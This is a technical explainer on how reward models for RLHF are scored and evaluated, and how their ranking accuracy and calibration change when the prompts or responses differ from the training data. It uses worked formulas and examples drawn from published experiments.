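# How reward model accuracy changes under distribution shift: controlled evaluations

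## What is a reward model, and what does its ranking accuracy measure?

A reward model scores responses to a prompt and is trained to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. Developers of language models need one because nobody can read and grade every answer a chatbot produces during training. Instead, people compare a limited number of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

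Reward models are usually evaluated by their ranking accuracy, which is how often the model gives a higher score to the response that someone has already marked as the better of a pair. Random guessing gets 50%. Accuracy also depends on which pairs are used. A reward model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly on familiar material may do worse on prompts in another language, or on answers from a chatbot that wasn't in its training data.

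### Collecting preference pairs

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label for the better one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives an early, detailed account of how Anthropic collected these pairs. Paid crowdworkers chatted with a language model about any text-based task they liked. At each of the model's turns, they saw two candidate replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation. In a separate exercise, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The interface recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers used this only to drop the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons, all between responses from a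 single language model.

Other projects ask for more than a binary choice. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce these answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Some collect a separate rating for each response, then pair the top-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

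The labeller can also be a language model. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained some of their own reward models on 270,000 pairs labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

A label records only which of two responses somebody preferred, so both may be wrong or both right. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, but they did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with broken web links.

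### From choices to scores

Most reward models turn choices into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength $p$, and that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Strengths must be positive, so it is convenient to write $p = e^{r}$ and let the score $r$ be any number. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that a labeller prefers the first is then

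$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the first response scores 2.0 and the second 0.8. The difference is 1.2, and $1/(1+e^{-1.2})$ is about 0.77, which means a 77% chance that the labeller picks the first. Scores of 102.0 and 100.8 would give the same 77%, because only the difference enters the formula, so a single score means nothing by itself. The comparisons also don't fix a common zero across prompts, since each one compares two responses to the same prompt.

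Training adjusts the reward model until the observed choices become as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ the loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

averaged over all pairs. In the example above, a labeller who chose the first response produces a loss of 0.26. Had the labeller chosen the second, the loss would be 1.46. Equal scores cost 0.69 either way. The pull on the score gap also differs: it equals the probability that the reward model had assigned to the outcome that did not happen, so it is 0.23 in the first case and 0.77 in the second. Surprising labels move the model most, and pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly move it at all. Developers usually make a single pass through the data for fear of overfitting, although Malik and colleagues found that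 more than one pass sometimes helped.

Something has to compute $r$, and there are three common ways, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) labels discriminative, generative and implicit:

- A scalar-head reward model is a language model with a small added layer that converts its internal representation of the prompt and response into one number.
- A judge is a language model that compares or grades responses in text, often after written reasoning.
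- An implicit reward comes from a language model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that fits the model to preference pairs without a separate reward model; the reward is $\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which grows as training makes the response more probable than it was under the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

A scalar-head reward model and an implicit reward model can share the same starting model, training pairs and loss, and differ only in how they compute the reward, as Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* Judges can be harder to match to the other two in this way. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a collection of human-labelled pairs, describes scalar-head reward models built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. An attempt to train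 a judge from the same model failed, so the team switched to a related model that already reasoned before answering.

### Using the scores

In reinforcement learning, the language model under training is the policy, written $\pi$. Each round starts with a prompt. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A brake is usual, because a policy free to chase the score can drift into text that no person would want. A frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, serves as the anchor, and the quantity that training maximizes is

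$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the frozen copy. It is the average, over the policy's responses, of the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the current policy and its probability under the frozen copy. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. With $\lambda = 0.05$, a response with a score of 2.0 and a log ratio of 10 has a penalized score of 2.0 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.5.

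Best-of-N uses a reward model without changing the language model's weights. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. A related method, rejection sampling, adds a training step that fine-tunes the language model on the highest-scoring responses to many prompts.

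Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both test a reward model more severely than ready-made pairs do. Best-of-N selects the highest-scoring response, so a single bad response with an inflated score can beat fifteen good ones. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more frequent, including those that score well by mistake.

### Ranking accuracy and its variants

For a set $S$ of preference pairs, ranking accuracy is

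$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r) \in S} \Big( \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_c) = r(x,y_r)\big] \Big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A tie in the scores counts as half, which is what a coin toss would earn. Four pairs with gaps of 3.0, 1.2, 0.1 and −0.4 between the chosen and the rejected response give an accuracy of 75%. The hair's-breadth win of 0.1 counts as much as the win of 3.0.

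Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, use a definition better suited to theory. They assume that a true reward exists and define accuracy as how often the reward model orders two responses the same way as the true reward, over pairs drawn from a stated distribution. The same reward model's accuracy can therefore differ from one distribution to another, even within one test set. When Bai and colleagues kept only the pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They suggested several causes: good answers are harder to tell apart, the training data contained fewer of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores.

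Experiments with people can't measure the true reward, so they use human labels, which are noisy. If people split 77 to 23 over a pair, the ranking from a reward model with exactly the right score gap will still differ from 23% of the labels, so 100% accuracy is not a realistic ceiling on such data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and the largest reward model's rankings matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers' did. This comparison used only about 320 pairs, and the researchers suspected the sample was poor because the reward model's accuracy on it was several points lower than on the full test set. An accuracy of 70% can therefore be mediocre on clear-cut pairs but excellent on pairs that people disagree about.

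*RewardBench 2* uses a harder variant for five of its six subject areas. Each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model is correct only if it scores the right one highest. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy. Malik and colleagues chose this format because it leaves more room between chance and the scores of strong reward models, which helps most on difficult subjects, where scores can fall close to chance.

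There is no simple conversion between accuracy on pairs and accuracy on a test with one right response out of four. A reward model that wins 90% of its pairwise comparisons would win three in a row 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but they are not, because all three involve the same right response. For a model that guesses at random, assuming independence gives a success rate of 12.5%, half the true rate of 25%. A score of 75% on the four-response test is therefore a much better result than 75% on pairs.

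The sixth subject area, Ties, covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score depends on both whether the reward model rates every right answer above every wrong one and whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right answers.

### Calibration

Doubling every score leaves the ranking accuracy unchanged but raises the gap from 1.2 to 2.4 and the implied probability from 77% to 92%. At most one of those probabilities can match how often people prefer the first response. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) defines a reward model's confidence in a pair as the Bradley–Terry probability of whichever response it scores higher, a number between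 0.5 and 1. A calibrated reward model correctly ranks 80 of 100 pairs for which its confidence is 0.8.

To put one number on the mismatch, they sort the pairs into ten equal bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{|D|}\,\Big|\,\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\,\Big|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of pairs in bin $m$, $|D|$ is the number of pairs overall, and conf and acc are the average confidence and the accuracy within the bin. An invented test set of 100 pairs, all of which happen to fall into three bins, shows the arithmetic:

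| Confidence bin | Pairs | Average confidence | Ranked correctly | Accuracy | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.40 × 0.00 = 0.000 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 30 | 0.95 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045 |

The expected calibration error is 0.06, and the accuracy is 67%. Three quarters of the error comes from the top bin, where the reward model is right 80% of the time at an average confidence of 95%. Such errors matter in training because the algorithm uses the scores themselves, so an exaggerated gap between two responses' scores also exaggerates the incentive to produce the higher-scoring one.

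Bai and colleagues checked this for their own reward models by plotting accuracy against the score gap. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the Bradley–Terry curve very closely, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. They concluded that the scores faithfully encoded people's preferences, at least on data like the training set.

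### Fitted to some responses, applied to others

The data a reward model scores rarely resembles its training data for long. The model learns from a collected set of prompts and from preference pairs whose responses come from particular language models, called generators. In reinforcement learning, it then has to score on-policy samples, which are responses drawn from the current policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the benchmark's prompts or responses differ substantially from those that come up in policy training. In best-of-N, the responses come from a fixed model, but the prompts are whatever users type.

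Developers try to keep the two sets close. According to Lambert, people in the field commonly assume that the best preference data comes from recent versions of the model under training, or at least from the same family, because different models phrase answers differently. Even a perfect match at the start does not last, because training is meant to change what the policy writes. The answers may become unlike anything the reward model was trained on, even if the rule for what counts as a better answer stays the same.

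In 2022, Anthropic addressed this problem by collecting comparisons of responses from newly trained policies. Over about five weeks, crowdworkers made 22,000 of these comparisons, and the researchers retrained both the reward model and the policy roughly once a week. Each new policy then wrote responses somewhat different from those used to train its reward model.

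## What does it mean to shift the inputs and hold the preferences fixed?

The probability of ending up with a particular preference pair, with prompt $x$, responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ and label $\ell$, is the product of three factors:

$$P(x, y_1, y_2, \ell) = P(x)\; P(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\; P(\ell \mid x, y_1, y_2).$$

A covariate shift changes the distribution of prompts, $P(x)$, or of responses, $P(y_1, y_2 \mid x)$, while the distribution of labels given those inputs, $P(\ell \mid x, y_1, y_2)$, stays fixed. A preference shift changes that label distribution. For example, moving a reward model from cooking questions to legal questions changes $P(x)$, and switching to a newer generator changes $P(y_1, y_2 \mid x)$. Having lawyers relabel pairs that crowdworkers had labelled changes $P(\ell \mid x, y_1, y_2)$.

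In statistics, a covariate is an input variable. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns from photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons of them. The pictures look different, but the correct labels stay the same. Preference shift is a case of concept shift, in which the same input gets a different label. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), concept shift is the hardest kind for any model, because the change happens outside the learning procedure. No model can withstand arbitrary changes to the rule it learned without new labels. A reward model that fails under preference shift may therefore only be out of date, while one that fails under covariate shift is wrong about preferences that haven't changed.

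Testing a reward model on somebody else's dataset usually changes the prompts, response styles and labelling instructions all at once. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one collection of helpfulness comparisons and tested them on others, where all three factors could differ. One 8-billion-parameter model, trained on HelpSteer3 with labels from a smaller reward model, beat that smaller model by 4.7 points on UltraFeedback but trailed it by 2.6 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Any of the three factors could explain the difference between these results.

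*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a way to split an observed drop in accuracy by cause. The method compares the model's performance under the old and new labelling rules on inputs that are common in both datasets. Suppose a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly on the old data and 66% on the new. On the kinds of pair that both datasets contain, it scores 77% by the old rule and 72% by the new one. Then 3 of the 14 lost points come from a larger share of familiar but hard pairs, 5 from the changed rule, and 6 from unfamiliar pairs. Only the 5 points are preference shift. The method fails if a policy's answers resemble nothing in the old data, because there are then no common pairs on which to compare the rules. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by fixing the rule in advance.

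### Five ways to hold the labels fixed

Translation is the simplest way to change the inputs while keeping the preferences fixed. If response A is a better summary than response B in English, it should still be better in French. LeVine and colleagues relied on this assumption when they machine-translated prompts and responses into three languages. The assumption fails when translation alters whatever made one response better. Translation software can improve a clumsy answer or add mistakes to a good one, and a preference that depended on a pun or on grammar may no longer hold.

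Experimenters can also edit a pair without changing its meaning, for example by rewording the prompt. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines a reward model as unstable on a pair if at least one edit from a set of meaning-preserving edits flips its ranking. Because one flip is enough, the result depends on how many edits the experimenter tries. If each of ten edits flips 3% of pairs independently, 26% of pairs will flip at least once. Edits that preserve meaning may still affect people's preferences, since some people prefer a list to a paragraph with the same content. LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words, and conceded that it was unclear whether the original labels still held after heavy editing.

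When a question has a checkable answer, the label doesn't depend on opinion. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used competition mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Each generator answered every question 20 times, and the researchers checked the answers against the known solution. They paired a correct response with an incorrect one from the same generator so that a judge couldn't succeed by recognizing one generator's style. The labeling standard is the same whichever generator wrote the responses, but a response with the right answer counts as correct even when its reasoning is wrong.

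This method also filters the questions, because a question yields no pair if a generator gets all 20 attempts right or all 20 wrong. The filtering left Gemma-2-9B, one of the weaker generators, with only 36% of the mathematics questions and removed many of the hard ones. It left Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest, with 47% and removed many of the easy ones. The remaining questions for each generator are mostly of medium difficulty.

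A gold reward model can label any number of new responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a set-up in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human labellers and a smaller one learns to imitate it. The gold model's weights are frozen, so its preferences stay fixed when the responses change. However, those preferences may not match people's. The gold model also learned from a limited set of pairs, so its scores may be wrong on unusual responses. When they are, the experiment counts the smaller model as mistaken for not reproducing the gold model's error.

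The remaining option is to have the same people label the new pairs under the same instructions. This is the closest to what developers care about, and the most expensive. People get tired and change their minds, and they may not know enough to judge the new pairs. A crowdworker who reliably picks the better recipe may be guessing about contract law. Formally, the rule hasn't changed, since it includes how that crowdworker would label legal questions, but the labels are noisier.

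Whichever method they use, researchers can check a sample of the labels by hand. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 distribution shifts, many from text written by ChatGPT. An undergraduate checked samples from seven of the datasets and agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average, but with only 61% in a dataset where the label recorded which of two Reddit comments had more upvotes.

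### Noisy labels lower the measured accuracy

Suppose a reward model agrees with the true preference on a share $a$ of pairs, and the labels agree with it on a share $q$. If the two make their errors independently, the reward model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

$$m = aq + (1-a)(1-q).$$

A reward model that is right 90% of the time will have a measured accuracy of 74% if the labels are 80% reliable (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and 66% if they are 70% reliable (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Switching from the first set of labels to the second would therefore lower measured accuracy by eight points, even though the reward model is equally good on both.

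Label quality does seem to vary a lot between datasets. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used an automatic tool to flag suspicious labels in five common collections:

| Dataset | Labelled by | Share of labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
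| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

If these were the true error rates, a reward model that is 90% accurate would score about 85% on UltraFeedback and 59% on HH-RLHF. The estimates are rough because the tool flags labels that a trained classifier rates as unlikely, and some of those will be correct labels on hard pairs. Still, a gap of that size could obscure most effects of covariate shift.

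The independence assumption is also doubtful. Pan and colleagues point out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, and a reward model is likely to make more errors on the same ones. With 10 reward-model errors and 20 label errors in 100 pairs, measured accuracy ranges from 70% if the errors never coincide to 90% if all 10 reward-model errors fall on mislabelled pairs, as happens when the reward model has learned the labellers' systematic errors. The formula gives 74%, near the bottom of that range.

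Noise in the training labels lowers measured accuracy much less than noise in the test labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on clean labels scored 84.3% on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. With 25% random noise in the training labels, it scored 80.4%. Replacing a quarter of the test labels with coin tosses would have lowered the clean-trained model's score to 75.7%. Random errors in the training labels partly cancel out across many pairs. A larger test set makes the accuracy estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias caused by errors in its labels.

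### Close pairs lower it too

Some pairs are simply closer than others. Let $\Delta$ be the true gap between the scores of the better and the worse response, and suppose the reward model estimates this gap with a normally distributed error of standard deviation $s$. It ranks the pair correctly unless the error outweighs the gap, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(\Delta / s),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. With $s = 1.5$ and a gap of 2, accuracy is $\Phi(1.33)$, or about 91%. Halve the gap to 1 and it falls to $\Phi(0.67)$, about 75%, with exactly the same reward model.

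Doubling the error to 3 while keeping the gap at 2 also gives 75%, because accuracy depends only on the ratio of the gap to the error. We therefore can't tell a harder test from a worse reward model by accuracy alone. This is a problem for experiments that swap generators, since a strong generator may write two good answers that are close in quality.

Close pairs usually have noisier labels as well. If the gaps are in Bradley–Terry units, a single labeller picks the better response 88% of the time at a gap of 2 and 73% of the time at a gap of 1. Together, the two effects lower measured accuracy from 81% to 61%, without any contribution from unfamiliar inputs. That is a drop of 20 points, compared with 16 points in true accuracy.

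### Training and testing on both distributions

The way to separate difficulty from mismatch is to train one reward model on distribution A and another on distribution B, then test both on both. Here is an invented example:

| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 80% | 68% |
| Trained on B | 76% | 73% |

The reward model trained on A scores 12 points lower on B than on A. But the one trained on B gets only 73% on B, so just 5 of the 12 points come from having the wrong training data. The other 7 remain even with the right training data, most likely because B is harder or its labels are noisier. The bottom row is misleading on its own because the reward model trained on B does better on A, where it is out of distribution, than on B.

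If B were the better training set overall, its advantage would have widened the gap on test B (5 points) and narrowed the gap on test A (4 points) by the same amount. Averaging the two gaps cancels that effect, so 4.5 points is a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost to mismatch.

Singh and colleagues used this design with responses from weak, mostly older generators as A and responses from stronger, newer ones as B. They kept only the questions that appeared in both A and B, so that harder questions couldn't be mistaken for harder responses. The two training sets were also the same size, with 70,000 samples each for mathematics.

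Clymer and colleagues use only the right-hand column of such a table. They divide the accuracy of the model trained elsewhere by the accuracy of a model tuned on the target data, and call the result "elicitation". In the example, it would be 68/73, or 93%. They also point out that in any crossed design, the model tuned on the target data may do well there for bad reasons. In their tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), particular prompts completely gave away the right answer, so they measured the tuned model on a version without those prompts. They also limited its tuning to 650 examples so that it would learn few new skills.

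The ratio has another problem, which is that it starts from zero when guessing already earns 50%. A coin toss on a test where the tuned model gets 80% would have an elicitation of 62.5%. It makes more sense to compare margins above chance:

$$\text{share of margin kept} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{mismatched}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{matched}} - 0.5}.$$

A coin toss now scores zero, and the reward model trained on A keeps 18/23 of the margin over chance on B, or 78%. Raw points don't show how much of that margin is lost. The same 10-point drop removes a quarter of it when accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, but all of it when accuracy falls from 60% to 50%.

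Margins also deal with label noise, provided it is independent and equally common in both tests. The formula for measured accuracy can be rearranged as

$$m - 0.5 = (2q - 1)(a - 0.5),$$

so noise shrinks every margin by the same factor. Take a reward model whose true accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. With 80% reliable labels it measures 74% and then 68%. The raw drop has shrunk from 10 points to 6, but the share of the margin kept is 75% either way.

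Singh and colleagues, however, count a judge as correct only if it picks the better response in both presentation orders, so chance accuracy is 25% rather than 50% if the two guesses are independent.

### When more data fixes the problem

More training data might eliminate a 4.5-point drop due to mismatch, or the drop might be permanent, depending on whether the reward model is correctly specified. A reward model is correctly specified if some setting of its weights reproduces the true preference probabilities exactly.

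If it is, covariate shift does no lasting harm. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that ordinary training on the old data is then as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. Once there are enough training examples, the excess loss on the new data is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\, \mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

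leaving out a logarithmic factor. Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and the matrices $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ (the Fisher information) measure how much the old and the new data reveal about each of the model's parameters. The trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal entries of the product.

Suppose people's choices depend only on accuracy and tone, and the reward model has one weight for each. The training pairs differ a lot in accuracy but very little in tone, so they carry as much information as the new data about the accuracy weight but only a hundredth as much about the tone weight. If the two weights don't interact, the trace is 1 + 100 = 101, compared with 2 when nothing shifts. The reward model then needs about 50 times as many training pairs to do as well as it would without the shift. If the training pairs never differed in tone, no number of them would be enough.

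Researchers disagree about whether real models meet this condition. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to come close. Ackermann and colleagues assume instead that the true human reward generally lies outside what a reward model can represent. A good reason to side with Ackermann and colleagues is that a reward model of any size gives each response a single score, and people's combined preferences don't always fit on a single scale.

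*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three people and three responses, here called brief, warm and thorough. One person ranks them in that order, another prefers warm, then thorough, then brief, and the last prefers thorough, then brief, then warm. Each person is consistent, but two out of three prefer brief to warm, two out of three prefer warm to thorough, and two out of three prefer thorough to brief. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so any scoring will get at least one of these comparisons wrong.

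Which comparison the reward model gets wrong depends on the policy that wrote the training responses. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model matches each response's average win rate against the responses in the data, rather than every individual comparison. Suppose half of the policy's responses are warm, a quarter are brief and a quarter are thorough. Brief answers then do well because they are mostly compared with warm ones, which they usually beat. Even with unlimited data, the fitted scores are about 0.17 for brief, 0 for warm and −0.17 for thorough, so the reward model misranks brief and thorough, the pair compared least often in its data. If half of the responses are thorough instead, the scores become 0.17 for warm, 0 for thorough and −0.17 for brief, and the model misranks brief and warm.

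Leaving out pairs of the same kind, a crossed test of these two reward models against the majority's preferences gives the following accuracies:

| | Tested on mostly warm responses | Tested on mostly thorough responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on mostly warm responses | 80% | 60% |
| Trained on mostly thorough responses | 60% | 80% |

The same people supply the preferences throughout, and the two tests are equally hard. The 20-point loss therefore comes entirely from the mismatch between the training and test inputs, and no amount of extra data from the original policy would recover it.

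Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model that takes both responses together as input and outputs the probability that a person prefers one to the other. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it would learn a probability of two out of three for each comparison, however often each kind of response appeared. A judge that compares two responses has the same advantage in principle. In practice the data is finite, and the model will be less accurate on the kinds of pair that were rarest in its training data, so Munos and colleagues expect it to depend less on the policy, but still to some extent.

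Ackermann and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The reward model that best fits the starting policy's responses is generally not the one that best fits a later policy's responses, and unlimited comparisons from the starting policy won't change this. In their view, this helps explain overoptimization, where the policy's scores keep rising while people find its answers no better, or worse. Developers can collect fresh comparisons, as Anthropic did, or retrain on the old ones with more weight on responses that the new policy is likely to write. Reweighting requires the old policy to have had some chance of producing those responses. Language models give every possible text a probability above zero, but many texts are so unlikely that they will never appear in the training data.

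## Do unfamiliar prompts or unfamiliar responses cost more accuracy?

In November 2023, LeVine and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled training data, published the first experiment to shift prompts and responses separately. They tested a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had built on DeBERTa, a small language model. Its training data included English comparisons between summaries, and the test used comparisons of the same kind. Each prompt was a text to summarize, and each response was a summary. The researchers machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish, one language at a time, and averaged the results:

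| Text (prompt) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | Points lost | Share of margin over chance lost | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | – | – | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 2.0 | 9% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 6.6 | 30% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 7.9 | 35% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by more than three times as many points as translating the texts. Results were similar across the three languages, with accuracy ranging from 70.2% to 70.4% for translated texts and from 65.2% to 66.4% for translated summaries.

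The two separate losses add up to 8.6 points, slightly more than the 7.9 points lost when both the text and the summary were in another language. A language mismatch may explain the difference, because translating only one of them pairs a French summary with an English text, or the reverse. If unfamiliar texts, unfamiliar summaries and the mismatch each lower accuracy by a fixed amount, the three drops imply losses of 1.6 points from the texts, 6.2 from the summaries and 0.4 from the mismatch.

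Translation errors could exaggerate how much accuracy falls on unfamiliar summaries. A mistake in one summary can make it worse than the other and reverse the correct label, whereas a mistake in the source text affects both summaries. If these reversals were independent of the reward model's errors, they would have to affect about 15% of pairs to explain the whole 30% loss of margin over chance (2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70). That seems high for translation between closely related languages, so the reward model itself probably got worse.

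This evidence still comes from one small model on one task, and French, German and Spanish are all related to English. Later tests cover many more languages.

### Confidence doesn't follow accuracy

The calibration error fell with translated texts and rose with translated summaries. If the reward model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error; otherwise it is lower. On that assumption, average confidence was about 87% in English, 81% with translated texts and 86% with translated summaries. Unfamiliar texts therefore lowered confidence more than accuracy, while with unfamiliar summaries the model made many more errors at almost the same confidence. LeVine and colleagues call the improvement in calibration with translated texts very slight, although the error fell by a quarter.

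They also varied the size of the shift by making their random word edits to the English originals at different rates. At a probability of 25% per word, a post about whether a relationship could be fixed contains the phrase "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". They ran every setting ten times with different random edits.

Damaging the summaries again lowered accuracy more than damaging the texts. Light damage to the summaries lowered accuracy faster than confidence, which left the reward model overconfident. Heavier damage lowered confidence too, and calibration error fell below its level on intact data. Low calibration error doesn't show that a reward model is useful, because one that guesses at 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. The translation results looked like those at about 15% damage, where the model was overconfident. A policy is also likely to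 produce mildly unfamiliar responses first as training moves it away from the reward model's data.

LeVine and colleagues don't claim that random edits represent any real shift. They doubt that the labels still hold after heavy editing, a concern that applies more to summaries than to texts. Random edits affect the two summaries differently and can make the better one worse than the other, while edits to the text leave both summaries intact. Some of the accuracy lost on heavily edited summaries may therefore be due to label noise. The 65.7% in the table doesn't come from this test, although a survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), attributes it to random word replacement.

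### Why a prompt's effect can cancel

Both responses in a pair share the same prompt, so part of any error that the prompt causes drops out of the comparison. A ranking depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it survives if translating the text lowers both by the same amount. In symbols, let $c(x)$ be any quantity that depends only on the prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

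*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) uses this identity to show that a shared offset leaves every pairwise ranking, every best-of-N choice and the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. The offset doesn't change the best policy in reinforcement learning either, because it adds the same amount to the objective whatever the policy outputs.

The cancellation doesn't have to be exact to matter. Suppose a shift adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, and the two errors have correlation $\rho$. The error in the gap then has a standard deviation of

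$$s = \sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

If the true gap is 1 and there are no other errors, accuracy is $\Phi(1/1.41)$, or 76%, when the two errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.9, it is $\Phi(1/0.45)$, or 99%. An unfamiliar prompt and a pair of unfamiliar responses could therefore cause equally large errors in the individual scores but result in accuracies 23 points apart. Errors from unfamiliar responses can also cancel, for instance if the reward model scores all French summaries too low by the same amount. But two responses can be unfamiliar in different ways, so their errors can differ more.

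Exact cancellation can't fully explain the translation results. A purely shared offset would have left accuracy and confidence unchanged, but both fell when the texts were translated. Translation must also have changed some of the score gaps between summaries.

Pairwise accuracy also doesn't reflect some damage to scores that developers compare across prompts, for example to keep the best 30% of a dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this kind of selection on six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. From each response's score they subtracted the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average human rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The part of the score shared by all responses to a prompt therefore carried useful information about quality.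 A shift that corrupted it would make the selection worse without lowering pairwise accuracy.

The shared part also affects attempts to detect unfamiliar inputs. LeVine and colleagues adapted a measure called the energy score, which needs only the two scores that the reward model gives a pair:

$$S = -\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}\big).$$

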